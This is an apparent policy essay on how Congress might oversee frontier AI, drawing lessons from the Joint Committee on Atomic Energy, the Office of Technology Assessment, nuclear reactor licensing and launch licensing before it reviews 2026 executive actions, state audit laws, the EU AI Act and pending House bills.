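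Senators who chair committees, or soon will, were less keen. Ron Wyden of Oregon, who is due to chair the Finance Committee, told the Associated Press, in a story carried by WFTV, that he would "want to see the specifics". Bernie Sanders of Vermont, who is also about to become a chairman, agreed that AI was a priority but did not immediately endorse a new committee. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense".

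Cruz's objection applies much more to the JCAE than to these plans. Luján promised that his committee would "complement, not displace" the others, and Hickenlooper and Van Hollen also wanted existing committees to continue their work. Cruz has an interest in protecting his committee's jurisdiction, but he could fairly ask what a new panel would do that his own could not. He also said he hoped the two parties could agree on how to deal with catastrophic risks.

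In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) preferred a bipartisan commission with members from government and the private sector. She noted that Congress had used commissions to rethink the government's role after the Cold War and after the September 11 attacks. A commission could draw on people who understand AI better than most legislators do, and it would not have to compete with committees for jurisdiction. But its ideas would take effect only if Congress adopted them. Congress declined the September 11 commission's advice on a joint committee, even though that commission was widely respected.

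On December 1 Senate Democrats chose Schumer over Van Hollen as majority leader in a secret ballot. The vote was 38 to 12, according to WPXI's *The Latest*, which cites three unnamed people who knew the outcome. *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* (Lee, 2026) also gives Van Hollen 12 votes. Van Hollen had promised a joint committee, so his defeat makes one somewhat less likely, but the vote was not on that idea. He had expected little disagreement with Schumer over the first hundred days, according to NPR's *Senate Democrats pick Chuck Schumer to serve as majority leader* (2026). Before the vote, Schumer's spokeswoman had said that he was preparing an AI agenda with the incoming heads of the existing committees.

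### Comparing their powers

The senators said much more about why Congress needs an AI committee than about what it could do:

| | JCAE | Senate select committee (Luján, Hickenlooper) | Joint committee (Van Hollen) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jurisdiction | All bills mainly about atomic energy | Shared with existing committees | Shared with existing committees |
| Bills | Could report them to both chambers | Recommendations, in Luján's version | Would work on legislation, but no reported power to send bills to a vote |
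| Subpoenas | Yes | None reported | None reported |
| Access to information | Agencies had to keep it informed | No reported duty on companies or agencies | No reported duty on companies or agencies |

The missing details matter because select committees vary widely in their powers. The House created one on the climate in 2019 that could neither write bills nor issue subpoenas. The Senate Intelligence Committee, also officially a select committee, can do both. A joint select committee can have even greater powers for a short time. In 2011 Congress created one on the federal deficit and promised that any plan supported by a majority of its 12 members would get a quick vote in both chambers, with no amendments. The members failed to agree on a plan, so Congress never held the vote.

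Existing congressional committees can subpoena technology companies. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats gain subpoena power in both chambers on January 3, 2027, and that many of them have already announced investigations of these companies. A new AI committee would help more by keeping a technical staff on one subject for years. The staff could notice, for example, that a company had described the same incident differently to two other committees.

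The duty to keep the committee informed would be harder to copy, because it fell on government agencies, which owned most of the nuclear program. A company that trains AI models has no general duty to tell Congress about a dangerous new ability or a failed safety test. Congress could require developers to report these to a federal agency, much as California requires them to report serious incidents to the state, and require the agency to keep the committee fully and currently informed. Members would then get regular information without having to guess what to request.

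This plan needs a law because a resolution cannot impose a reporting duty on companies. To create only the committee, the Senate can set up a select committee by its own resolution, or the two chambers can agree on a joint committee without the President's signature. The JCAE had a stronger position because a statute created it. President Trump has repeatedly argued that AI needs little regulation, so he might well veto a similar statute. Even a Senate resolution could need 60 votes to overcome a determined minority, and Hickenlooper expected the Democrats to have at most 56 seats.

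An AI committee should not copy the JCAE's exclusive jurisdiction. Although separate committees can waste time and make a company answer the same question several times, one can still investigate if another becomes too friendly with the industry, as Hill did when he looked into a contract that the JCAE had let through. That risk is real for AI, since many legislators want American companies to stay ahead of China's. Schumer's spokeswoman promised laws that would address serious risks "while keeping America at the forefront of innovation". JCAE members would have been comfortable with a similar promise about atomic energy, and they usually put progress first.

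## Technical advice and public hearings in Congress

Members of the JCAE could argue with the AEC because they had studied one subject for years. Most legislators who vote on a new technology have to rely on experts, and the experts who know a project best often want to build it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes Senator Edward Bartlett, who complained in 1963 that committees too often took advice from "the very scientists who have conceived the program". Congress tried to remedy this by hearing outside witnesses in public and, from 1972 to 1995, by having its own office of technical advisers.

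### The National Data Center

In 1965 a committee of economists led by Richard Ruggles of Yale proposed a National Data Center. According to *Statistical Dèjá Vu* (Kraus, 2013), twenty federal agencies held more than 600 major data sets, on about 100 million punched cards and 30,000 computer tapes, and researchers often could not find out what data existed. The center would preserve these files and make them compatible, so that researchers could link them.

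Linking a person's tax record to their school record requires keeping a name or number attached to both. The economists only wanted to study patterns across thousands of people, but the linked file could also be used to compile a dossier on any individual in it.

A House subcommittee under Cornelius Gallagher, a New Jersey Democrat, held three days of hearings in July 1966. Ruggles defended the plan, along with Edgar Dunn, who had reviewed it for the Bureau of the Budget, and Raymond Bowman, the bureau's head of statistics. They could not clearly explain how the center would differ from a system of dossiers, although senators had raised the same concern in June. Dunn wrote to colleagues afterwards that he did not have "the foggiest idea" what had set off the controversy, but he later called his neglect of privacy "a gigantic oversight".

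The critics included the writer Vance Packard and Paul Baran, an engineer who had helped design communication networks. *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2022) quotes Baran's warning that many large computers with remote access, "if interconnected", could endanger privacy. If he was right, refusing to build a central archive would not remove the danger.

The government gave up the plan gradually. In February 1967 the budget director agreed that the center would hold only summaries and samples. In August 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing it until there was a way to protect privacy, and by 1970 the budget office had stopped work on it. The hearings and the hostile press coverage were probably the main cause, but the plan had other problems. The Census Bureau doubted that computers could match most government records, and statisticians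 disagreed about the design. Bowman, the plan's main advocate in the government, retired in 1969.

The agencies kept their separate files. A Senate study later found 858 federal data banks with more than 1.25 billion records on individuals, and Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974 to regulate such records. Gallagher's subcommittee had asked a good question about what the center might become, but stopping the center didn't solve the problem Baran had raised.

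### Missile defense

In November 1967 the Army named the first ten areas it would survey for anti-ballistic missile (ABM) sites. Eight were near major cities, according to *Stopping Sentinel* (2019), and the proposed Seattle site was inside the city limits. Many residents objected because the interceptors would carry nuclear warheads. In March 1969 President Richard Nixon changed the plan to protect mainly missile silos in the countryside, and it was now called Safeguard.

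Congressional committees heard scientists on both sides of the Safeguard debate. Herbert York, a former head of research at the Pentagon, testified to a House subcommittee in June. He endorsed Nixon's aim of keeping the nuclear deterrent credible but opposed Safeguard as a way to do it (York, 1969, *York Testifies on ABM*). Hans Bethe also testified against the system. These critics were hard to dismiss because they had learned the subject while working for the government and no longer needed the Pentagon's approval to speak.

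The sharpest technical dispute was over how many of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles would survive a Soviet first strike without Safeguard. George Rathjens of MIT estimated about a quarter, or 250. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago, estimated about 5 percent, or 50. They made different assumptions about how much blast a silo could withstand and whether the Soviets could replace missiles that failed at launch. Few senators could check either calculation. In 1971, two years after the Senate voted, a committee of the Operations Research Society of America largely supported Wohlstetter's analysis. Even an accurate estimate would not have settled whether Safeguard was needed, because 50 missiles and a fleet of submarines might have been enough to deter an attack.

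Opposition to ABM spending had grown quickly. In June 1968 senators rejected a ban on it by 52 votes to 34. A year later the Armed Services Committee approved Safeguard by only 10 to 7. According to the University of Toronto Libraries' *30 June 1969*, the Canadian ambassador reported that most commentators could not remember an earlier minority report against a major defense system.

On August 6, 1969, the Senate defeated three amendments to restrict Safeguard. The first, from Margaret Chase Smith, a Maine Republican, would have stopped even research on the system and lost 89 to 11. Smith then offered a version that left research on other systems alone, which tied 50–50, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 91st Congress > Senate > Vote 54*. A tie defeats an amendment, and Vice President Spiro Agnew also voted against it. The third amendment, which would have allowed research but not deployment,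 lost 51 to 49.

Scientific testimony influenced at least some of these votes. In the Congressional Record, Senator Edmund Muskie credits "an impressive array of scientific skepticism" with persuading him. The Vietnam War had also made senators more willing to challenge the Pentagon, and the sites near cities had already turned many voters against the system.

Safeguard went ahead, and an attempt to block more sites failed in 1970. In 1972 a treaty with the Soviet Union limited each country to two sites. According to the U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*, the administration then dropped a plan to defend Washington because Congress and the public opposed it. The Army finished only one site, in North Dakota, and shut it down in 1976.

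### The supersonic transport

In the 1960s the government agreed to pay most of the cost of developing the supersonic transport (SST), a passenger aircraft that would fly faster than sound. Boeing won the contract. In 1969 President Nixon had a panel led by Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist, review the project. The panel recommended ending federal support, and the White House kept the report secret. Garwin testified against the aircraft in 1970 without disclosing the report. The government released it only in August 1971, after a lawsuit.

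By then Congress had ended the program. The Senate first removed the program's $289.9 million from a spending bill in December 1970, by 52 votes to 41, according to Voteview. After a temporary compromise, the House voted against further funding in March 1971 by 215 to 204, and the Senate followed by 51 to 46 (The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST*). According to Time's *How the SST Died*, Nixon telephoned Senator John Sherman Cooper, a Kentucky Republican, to plead for his support. Cooper and Smith both voted no.

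James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist at the University of Arizona, told a House subcommittee in March that water vapor from a fleet of SSTs could thin the ozone layer and cause thousands of extra cases of skin cancer. Congressional supporters of the aircraft mocked him for also studying reports of flying saucers instead of challenging his chemistry. Later that year the chemist Harold Johnston argued that nitrogen oxides in the exhaust were a greater threat to ozone than water vapor, so McDonald had found a real problem but probably blamed the wrong chemical.

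Cost and noise probably mattered more than ozone. HistoryLink recounts that Boeing had to abandon its original swing-wing design and costs kept rising. People also didn't want sonic booms over their homes. The House had just begun to record how each member voted on amendments of this kind, so supporters could no longer hide their votes from constituents. Boeing immediately laid off 7,500 workers. Congress could stop the aircraft because Boeing would not pay for it alone.

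### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to inform it early about the likely benefits and harms of new technologies. Representative Chuck Mosher told the House that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the experts of executive agencies.

A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties in each chamber, set policy for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The chair alternated between the House and the Senate. A committee chair could request a study independently or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board could also request one, and the director could start one after consulting the board.

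For a study, staff at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) assembled a panel of outside advisers, hired contractors for parts of the work and sent drafts to reviewers. The finished report set out options, with arguments for and against each, but did not tell Congress which to choose. OTA's budget rose from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. Congress limited it to 143 employees for its last decade, though it also used many contractors. It produced about 750 reports and other papers.

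### Software for a war nobody could rehearse

OTA's study of missile-defense software tested this system on a subject where experts strongly disagreed. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a program to shoot down Soviet missiles with weapons in space and on the ground. Software would have to find the missiles, distinguish warheads from decoys and assign weapons to the warheads within about half an hour.

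David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned in June 1985 from a panel advising the SDI office on this software. He gave several reasons why nobody could trust it:

- An engineer can test a bridge under a few loads and be fairly confident about the loads in between. A program can handle one input correctly and fail on a nearly identical one.
- Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions without a nuclear war.
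- Programmers normally find serious errors once people start using a system, but this battle would end before they could fix anything.
- The Soviet Union would choose the decoys and tactics, and the programmers would have to guess what they were.

Parnas argued that nobody could ever have good grounds for believing the software would work, though he did not claim to have proved that it would fail.

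The rest of the panel disagreed. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that suitable software could be built using technology achievable within several years. The group accepted that there were "inflexible limits" to how complex and reliable software could be, so it wanted a defense whose parts needed little coordination. Engineers could then test a small part and estimate how the whole would perform.

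This was a good answer to the problem of size, but it worked only if the parts failed independently. Suppose a defense has three layers, and each stops 80 percent of the warheads that reach it. If their failures are independent, only 0.8 percent get through (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if all three layers use a program with the same error, they might fail together and let nearly everything through. Testing one layer would reveal the error only if the test triggered it.

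In a 1985 spending law, Congress required the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to examine the dispute and produce a classified study and an unclassified version. OTA's *SDI* (1988) lists an advisory panel of 18 people, including Parnas, Garwin, Charles Seitz from the Eastport group, and executives from defense contractors. One panel member became the SDI office's chief scientist before the report appeared.

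OTA finished the classified version in August 1987 but did not reach a partial agreement with the Pentagon on what it could publish until the end of March 1988. The Pentagon still blocked the last three chapters, on how an enemy might defeat the system. OTA objected that the Soviets would learn nothing new from the deleted material and that withholding it "stifles rational public debate". It published those chapters' headings and main conclusions anyway.

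On optimistic assumptions, OTA thought the first version of the system might be ready between 1995 and 2000 and might destroy from a few warheads to a modest fraction of them. Its view of the software was closer to Parnas's than to Eastport's. It called dependable software for more advanced versions a "formidable challenge", mainly because realistic testing was so difficult.

Newspapers made the conclusion sound more certain. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* reported that the system would likely fail catastrophically the first time it was used. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, OTA had made the weaker claim that there was a "significant probability" of such a failure. The foundation, a conservative think tank, still listed that claim among the critics' "incorrect assertions". The government never built the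 system, so the claim was never tested.

### Why Congress closed OTA

Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) most often complained that it was slow, because a full report could take 18 months or more. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House Science Committee, said reports often arrived well after decisions had been made. Defenders replied that OTA's staff also provided testimony, briefings and short papers while they worked on the reports. Representative Rush Holt said many of the reports were still useful years later, but this did little to help committees that had needed them before a vote.

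Some Republicans also considered OTA partisan. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation praised OTA's quality controls but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit the Strategic Defense Initiative. OTA's director had three experts review the disputed OTA paper, and they advised him not to withdraw it. The foundation replied that the reviewers were also unsympathetic to missile defense. Holt thought OTA's analysts were simply reporting their belief that the technology wouldn't work as claimed.

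OTA's evenly divided board protected well against bias in its reports, but less well against bias in its choice of topics. Committee chairs could request studies, and Democrats controlled the House for nearly all of OTA's existence, so OTA could spend most of its time on Democrats' questions even if it answered every question fairly.

The third complaint was that OTA duplicated work done elsewhere. Representative Ron Packard, who led the effort to close OTA, admitted that it had "done a good job" but thought GAO and the Congressional Research Service could do the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors, not scientists, and that the research service was busy answering members' requests. Other defenders noted that the National Academies usually recommend a policy, while many legislators want a fair account of their options.

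Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and cutting one of Congress's own agencies, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), was an easy way to show that they meant it. Representative Amo Houghton proposed moving most of OTA into the Congressional Research Service at about two-thirds of its budget, but the proposal did not become law. OTA closed in 1995. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it. The House voted to provide $6 million in 2019, but the final spending law left the money out.

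GAO gradually took over some of this work. It produced 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019. In 2019 it also created a dedicated science and technology office, which it planned to expand from 49 analysts to 140. In April 2025 GAO published an assessment of generative AI's effects on people and the environment, which found that developers disclosed little about their energy and water use. GAO's scientists can explain to Congress what information is missing, but they have no general right to get it from a private developer's records.

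### Closed sessions on AI

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organized nine "AI Insight Forums" where senators heard from technology executives, researchers, union leaders and civil rights groups. Participants' written statements were available, but the public and the press could not watch the discussions. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) object that the Senate has never released a full record. They argue that secrecy helped stall AI legislation, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or why they were needed.

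The first objection is stronger than the second. Other committees held ordinary hearings on AI in 2023, and those produced no major law either. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations, which may better explain the lack of a law. But without a record, outsiders cannot check what executives told the senators. In 1955, by contrast, a congressional subcommittee held nine days of hearings on automation and published its recommendations, which *Lessons From 1955* (Frazier, 2025) describes as still a good model for AI policy.

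Open discussion can also be superficial. At a House roundtable in April 2026, members asked about pornographic images, military uses, energy and how to attract AI companies to their districts, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026). One member asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," and recommended more research on safety. Members had little chance to test that answer in a single session covering so many subjects.

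On September 14, 2026, Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of advanced models, Chinese access to chips and the threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, wanted Congress to meet with leading AI executives. Bartlett would probably have objected that Congress would again be hearing from the people who had conceived the program.

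There are good reasons to hold some of these meetings in private. A company can describe a weakness it has not yet fixed, and an intelligence official can explain how the government knows which chips China has. Witnesses may also admit doubts they would hide from investors. But outside experts cannot correct mistakes made in closed meetings, and senators who become worried may be unable to tell voters why.

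Much of a technical dispute may not need to be secret. The Eastport panel's discussions and report were unclassified, although its subject was a defense against nuclear attack. Senators could discuss in public how a company tests its models and what the tests could miss, and keep the details of particular weaknesses for a closed session. They could also require a public version of any classified briefing, as Congress did in 1985 for OTA's study. They should set a deadline for it, since the Pentagon took seven months to agree to the release of most of OTA's report.

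## Licensing privately owned reactors, rockets and AI models

A senator who hears something alarming about an AI model has no ordinary way to stop the company from releasing it. By contrast, from 1954 a company could own a nuclear reactor but could not build or run one until the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) agreed that it was safe enough.

### Two permits for one reactor

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the government's monopoly on reactors, though the government still owned the enriched fuel until Congress changed that in 1964. After amendments in 1957 and 1962, a power reactor went through these steps:

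1. The company applied for a construction permit. It described the site, its finances and a preliminary design, and analyzed what could go wrong.
2. The AEC's staff reviewed the application. So did the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, which published its conclusions.
3. A three-member board, usually with two technical experts, held a public hearing. People whose interests the reactor might affect could join the case and question the company's witnesses.
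4. The company built the plant while AEC inspectors checked the work.
5. The company applied for an operating license with its final design. The staff and the advisory committee reviewed it again, and an affected person could request a second hearing.
6. The license lasted up to 40 years. The AEC could inspect the plant, order changes, or suspend or revoke the license.

The AEC required "reasonable assurance" for a construction permit that the finished reactor could run at the proposed site without undue risk to the public, but it did not require a complete design. Companies could therefore start building a new type of reactor before solving every problem, but the AEC made its final safety decision after they had spent most of the money.

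For reactors licensed as research and development projects, the 1954 Act also allowed only the minimum regulation needed to protect the public and national defense. The AEC licensed nearly all power reactors this way until 1970.

### Fermi 1

In January 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor called Fermi 1 on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. It was to be a fast breeder, a type that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, cooled by liquid sodium. Engineers had little experience with the type. Two months earlier, the core of a small government breeder in Idaho had partly melted during an experiment.

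The advisory committee reported in June 1956 that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. It had not found the design unsafe, but it wanted more experiments and doubted they would be finished within the company's schedule.

The AEC did not publish this report. Commissioner Thomas Murray told members of Congress about it, and Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the JCAE, asked for a copy. The AEC offered him one if the committee would keep it confidential, and he refused. On August 4 the AEC issued the construction permit over Murray's objection, on condition that the company resolve the safety questions before it ran the reactor.

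Three labor unions, including the United Auto Workers, challenged the permit. The AEC held a hearing and confirmed its decision in 1959. A federal appeals court ruled for the unions in 1960, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 1961 by seven votes to two. The majority accepted that the AEC could make a provisional finding and leave the definitive one for the operating license. It trusted the AEC to ignore the money the company would have spent by then. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, called the AEC's approach "light-hearted" and thought that once a company had invested millions, momentum would favor the company.

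Fermi 1 started up in 1963. On October 5, 1966, a loose zirconium plate blocked the flow of sodium, and two of the 105 fuel assemblies partly melted. Engineers had added such plates late in the design as an extra safety measure. The operators shut the reactor down, and no dangerous amount of radiation escaped. The plant restarted in 1970 and closed for good in 1972.

The containment and the shutdown system worked, so the accident doesn't show that the permit was a mistake. But the advisory committee was right that nobody understood the reactor very well, and later reviewers missed the plate. The dispute also improved the law. In 1957 Congress made the advisory committee permanent by statute and required it to publish its reports on license applications. Congress also required hearings.

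### Insurance for a very large accident

These changes were part of the Price-Anderson Act, whose main purpose was to limit what the industry could owe. Insurers would cover a reactor for at most $60 million, and manufacturers would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. The Act required owners of large reactors to buy the private insurance, added up to $500 million from the government, and capped everyone's liability at the combined $560 million.

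Congress knew that an accident could cost far more. In March 1957 the AEC had published WASH-740, a study by Brookhaven National Laboratory. In its worst case, a reactor about 30 miles from a large city released half of its radioactive products and nothing contained them, causing an estimated 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. The $560 million would have covered 8 percent of the property damage alone.

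The experts Brookhaven consulted guessed that each reactor had between a one in 100,000 and a one in a billion chance of such an accident each year. With a hundred reactors, that means between one accident in a thousand years and one in ten million years. Congress could not learn much from a range that wide. In 1965 the AEC finished an update for larger reactors, in which the worst case was up to 45,000 deaths. It chose not to publish the update and released the papers only in 1973.

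The Act subsidized reactor owners, because they did not pay for the risk above the cap. It also made some compensation more certain, since a bankrupt utility might have paid victims very little. In 1975 Congress began shifting the cost to the industry by making every owner contribute after a serious accident at any plant. This gave owners a financial reason to care how safely their competitors operated.

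### How the AEC lost its double role

Two disputes in the early 1970s made it hard for the AEC to go on both promoting nuclear power and regulating it.

The first concerned the Calvert Cliffs plant on Chesapeake Bay. A law in force since January 1970 required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their decisions. Under the AEC's rules, hearing boards did not have to consider those effects unless someone raised them, and they had to accept other agencies' standards on matters such as hot water discharge. In July 1971 a federal appeals court rejected these rules. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that the AEC's reading "makes a mockery of the Act". The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, did not appeal. He told industry leaders that the agency's duty was to the public and that they should fight their own political battles.

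The other dispute was about emergency cooling. Radioactive products in a reactor's fuel keep producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, pumps would have to flood the core quickly or it could melt. In tests on a small model in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water flowed out through the break before it reached the core. The AEC replied that the model was very different from a real reactor, and issued interim rules that relied on computer calculations.

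Opponents raised the problem at one plant hearing after another, so in January 1972 the AEC opened a single national hearing. The hearing filled 125 days over about a year and a half. The Union of Concerned Scientists questioned the AEC's own researchers. Several of them testified that the evidence did not support the agency's confidence, and some complained that headquarters had discouraged their doubts. In December 1973 the AEC lowered its temperature limit for the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and required more cautious calculations.

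Later tests on a larger experimental reactor suggested that emergency cooling worked better than the calculations predicted. The critics may therefore have overestimated the danger, but they were right that the evidence was weak. The AEC could not have known in 1971 how well the cooling would work, and without the hearing it might not have had to admit that it didn't know.

In October 1974 Congress gave the AEC's licensing and safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its research and weapons work to another agency. Most of the regulators moved to the new commission, so their habits changed more slowly than the law. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) praises the 1954 Act for putting private reactors under one central federal authority, and recommends an equally clear and centralized system for AI. A single regulator is simpler for companies,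 but Congress broke up the AEC twenty years after that Act because too few people trusted it to put safety ahead of growth.

### Private rockets

Governments agreed to supervise private spaceflight before it existed. The Soviet Union at first wanted to reserve space for states, while the United States wanted to allow companies too. They compromised in Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which allows private activities but requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". Each state is also responsible to the others for what its companies do. A 1972 convention made the launching state liable for damage on the ground even if nobody was at fault, which gave governments a financial reason to supervise well.

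The United States had no proper procedure for licensing private launches when Space Services, a small Texas company, launched the first privately funded American rocket to reach space in 1982. The company had to collect approvals from several agencies, including an arms export license from the State Department, because the rocket was considered to be leaving the country. In 1984 Congress replaced this arrangement with a launch license from the Department of Transportation. The department's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has issued the licenses since 1995.

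The FAA examines the danger to people not involved in the flight. Under its current rules, the expected number of casualties among the public must not exceed 1 in 10,000 per launch. The FAA must normally decide on an application within 180 days. If it misses the deadline, the company does not automatically get a license, but the Department of Transportation must report the delay to Congress.

Since 1988 the government and launch companies have shared liability under an arrangement similar to Price-Anderson. The FAA estimates the largest loss that is reasonably probable, and the company insures itself for that amount, up to $500 million for claims by outsiders. Congress may then pay claims above the insurance, up to a limit originally set at $1.5 billion and adjusted for inflation. So if the FAA required $300 million of insurance and an accident caused $1 billion of damage, insurers would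 pay the first $300 million and the government could pay the other $700 million. Unlike a reactor owner in 1957, the company is liable for any claims that remain after the federal limit is reached.

The FAA licenses space launches and returns to Earth, and other agencies license radio signals and cameras, but no agency has clear general authority over newer activities in orbit, such as repairing another company's satellite. Congress has also barred the FAA from regulating most aspects of passenger safety on spacecraft until 2028. The FAA's space office is also legally required to promote the industry it licenses, and the same combination of roles damaged the AEC.

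Companies sometimes go ahead without permission. In December 2020 SpaceX launched a prototype of its Starship rocket after the FAA had refused to waive its limit on risk to the public. The agency made the company investigate and change its procedures before the next flight, but did not fine it.

### Voluntary review of AI models

The federal government has no comparable license for AI. President Donald Trump set up a voluntary substitute on June 2, 2026, with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order told agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted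 partners, whom the developer and the government choose together.

The White House had postponed a nearly identical order in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14.

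The order expressly does not authorize a mandatory license or permit for new models, and it gives nobody a right they could enforce in court. It covers only cyber capabilities, so the government could review a model without testing whether it helps people make biological weapons. The public cannot see the tests or the threshold.

The review may be less voluntary in practice than it looks. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market under export law, which the order's disclaimer did not affect. In July, Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, described the result as a "secretive, ad hoc licensing system". In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, wrote that a bill requiring approval before every release would in effect formalize the administration's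 current approach. They made that remark in passing, and it is weak evidence of how individual reviews have gone. But a company that saw what happened to Anthropic would probably hesitate to release a model while officials still objected.

In late September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a separate accord at the White House. It relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The White House group on superintelligence has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. A company that misses the deadline would embarrass itself, but no court could punish it for breaking the accord.

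### Audits in Illinois and powers in Europe

Illinois's SB 315 resembles the California and New York laws on safety plans and incident reports, but it is the only one of the three that requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The audits are annual and begin in 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a law firm's guide to the new rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the law.

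An audit of this kind checks whether a developer complies with its obligations, including the safety plan it wrote for itself, so a weak plan could pass if the developer followed it. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, makes this criticism of a similar national audit that OpenAI proposed. The auditor would test whether the company followed its own plan, but not whether its public report was complete or its deletions justified.

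The European Union has gone further without requiring a license. Since August 2, 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, test their models and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing that threshold.

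On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can defend itself before the Commission and in court. Because the developer can release a model without prior approval, the Commission may find a dangerous fault only after people have started using it.

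### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026, would combine audits with an emergency power. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the company:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it and report critical safety incidents.
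- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years must also publish a safety plan, follow it and undergo an annual audit.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization". This evaluator has access to the company's unredacted records at any time, and judges whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh it.

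An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day.

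This procedure would have given Anthropic most of what it lacked in June, including written reasons and conditions for lifting the order. Under the bill, federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. An official could still try to cite another reason, such as foreign military intelligence, so Congress should probably amend export law at the same time, as Beier and MacCarthy recommend.

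Trahan released a summary of a revised version on November 19. The July bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covered. The revision would override only state laws weaker than its own rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

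The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The outline called for mandatory safety plans, civil penalties, an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and freedom for states to go further. A fuller draft followed about two weeks later. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the main bills. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal standards, the Commerce Secretary could block a release, and developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to others. The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, could also limit how quickly a company's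 models gained new abilities.

The emergency power in the SAFE AI Act would start almost at once, but most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months. By then, developers may have replaced their current models several times.

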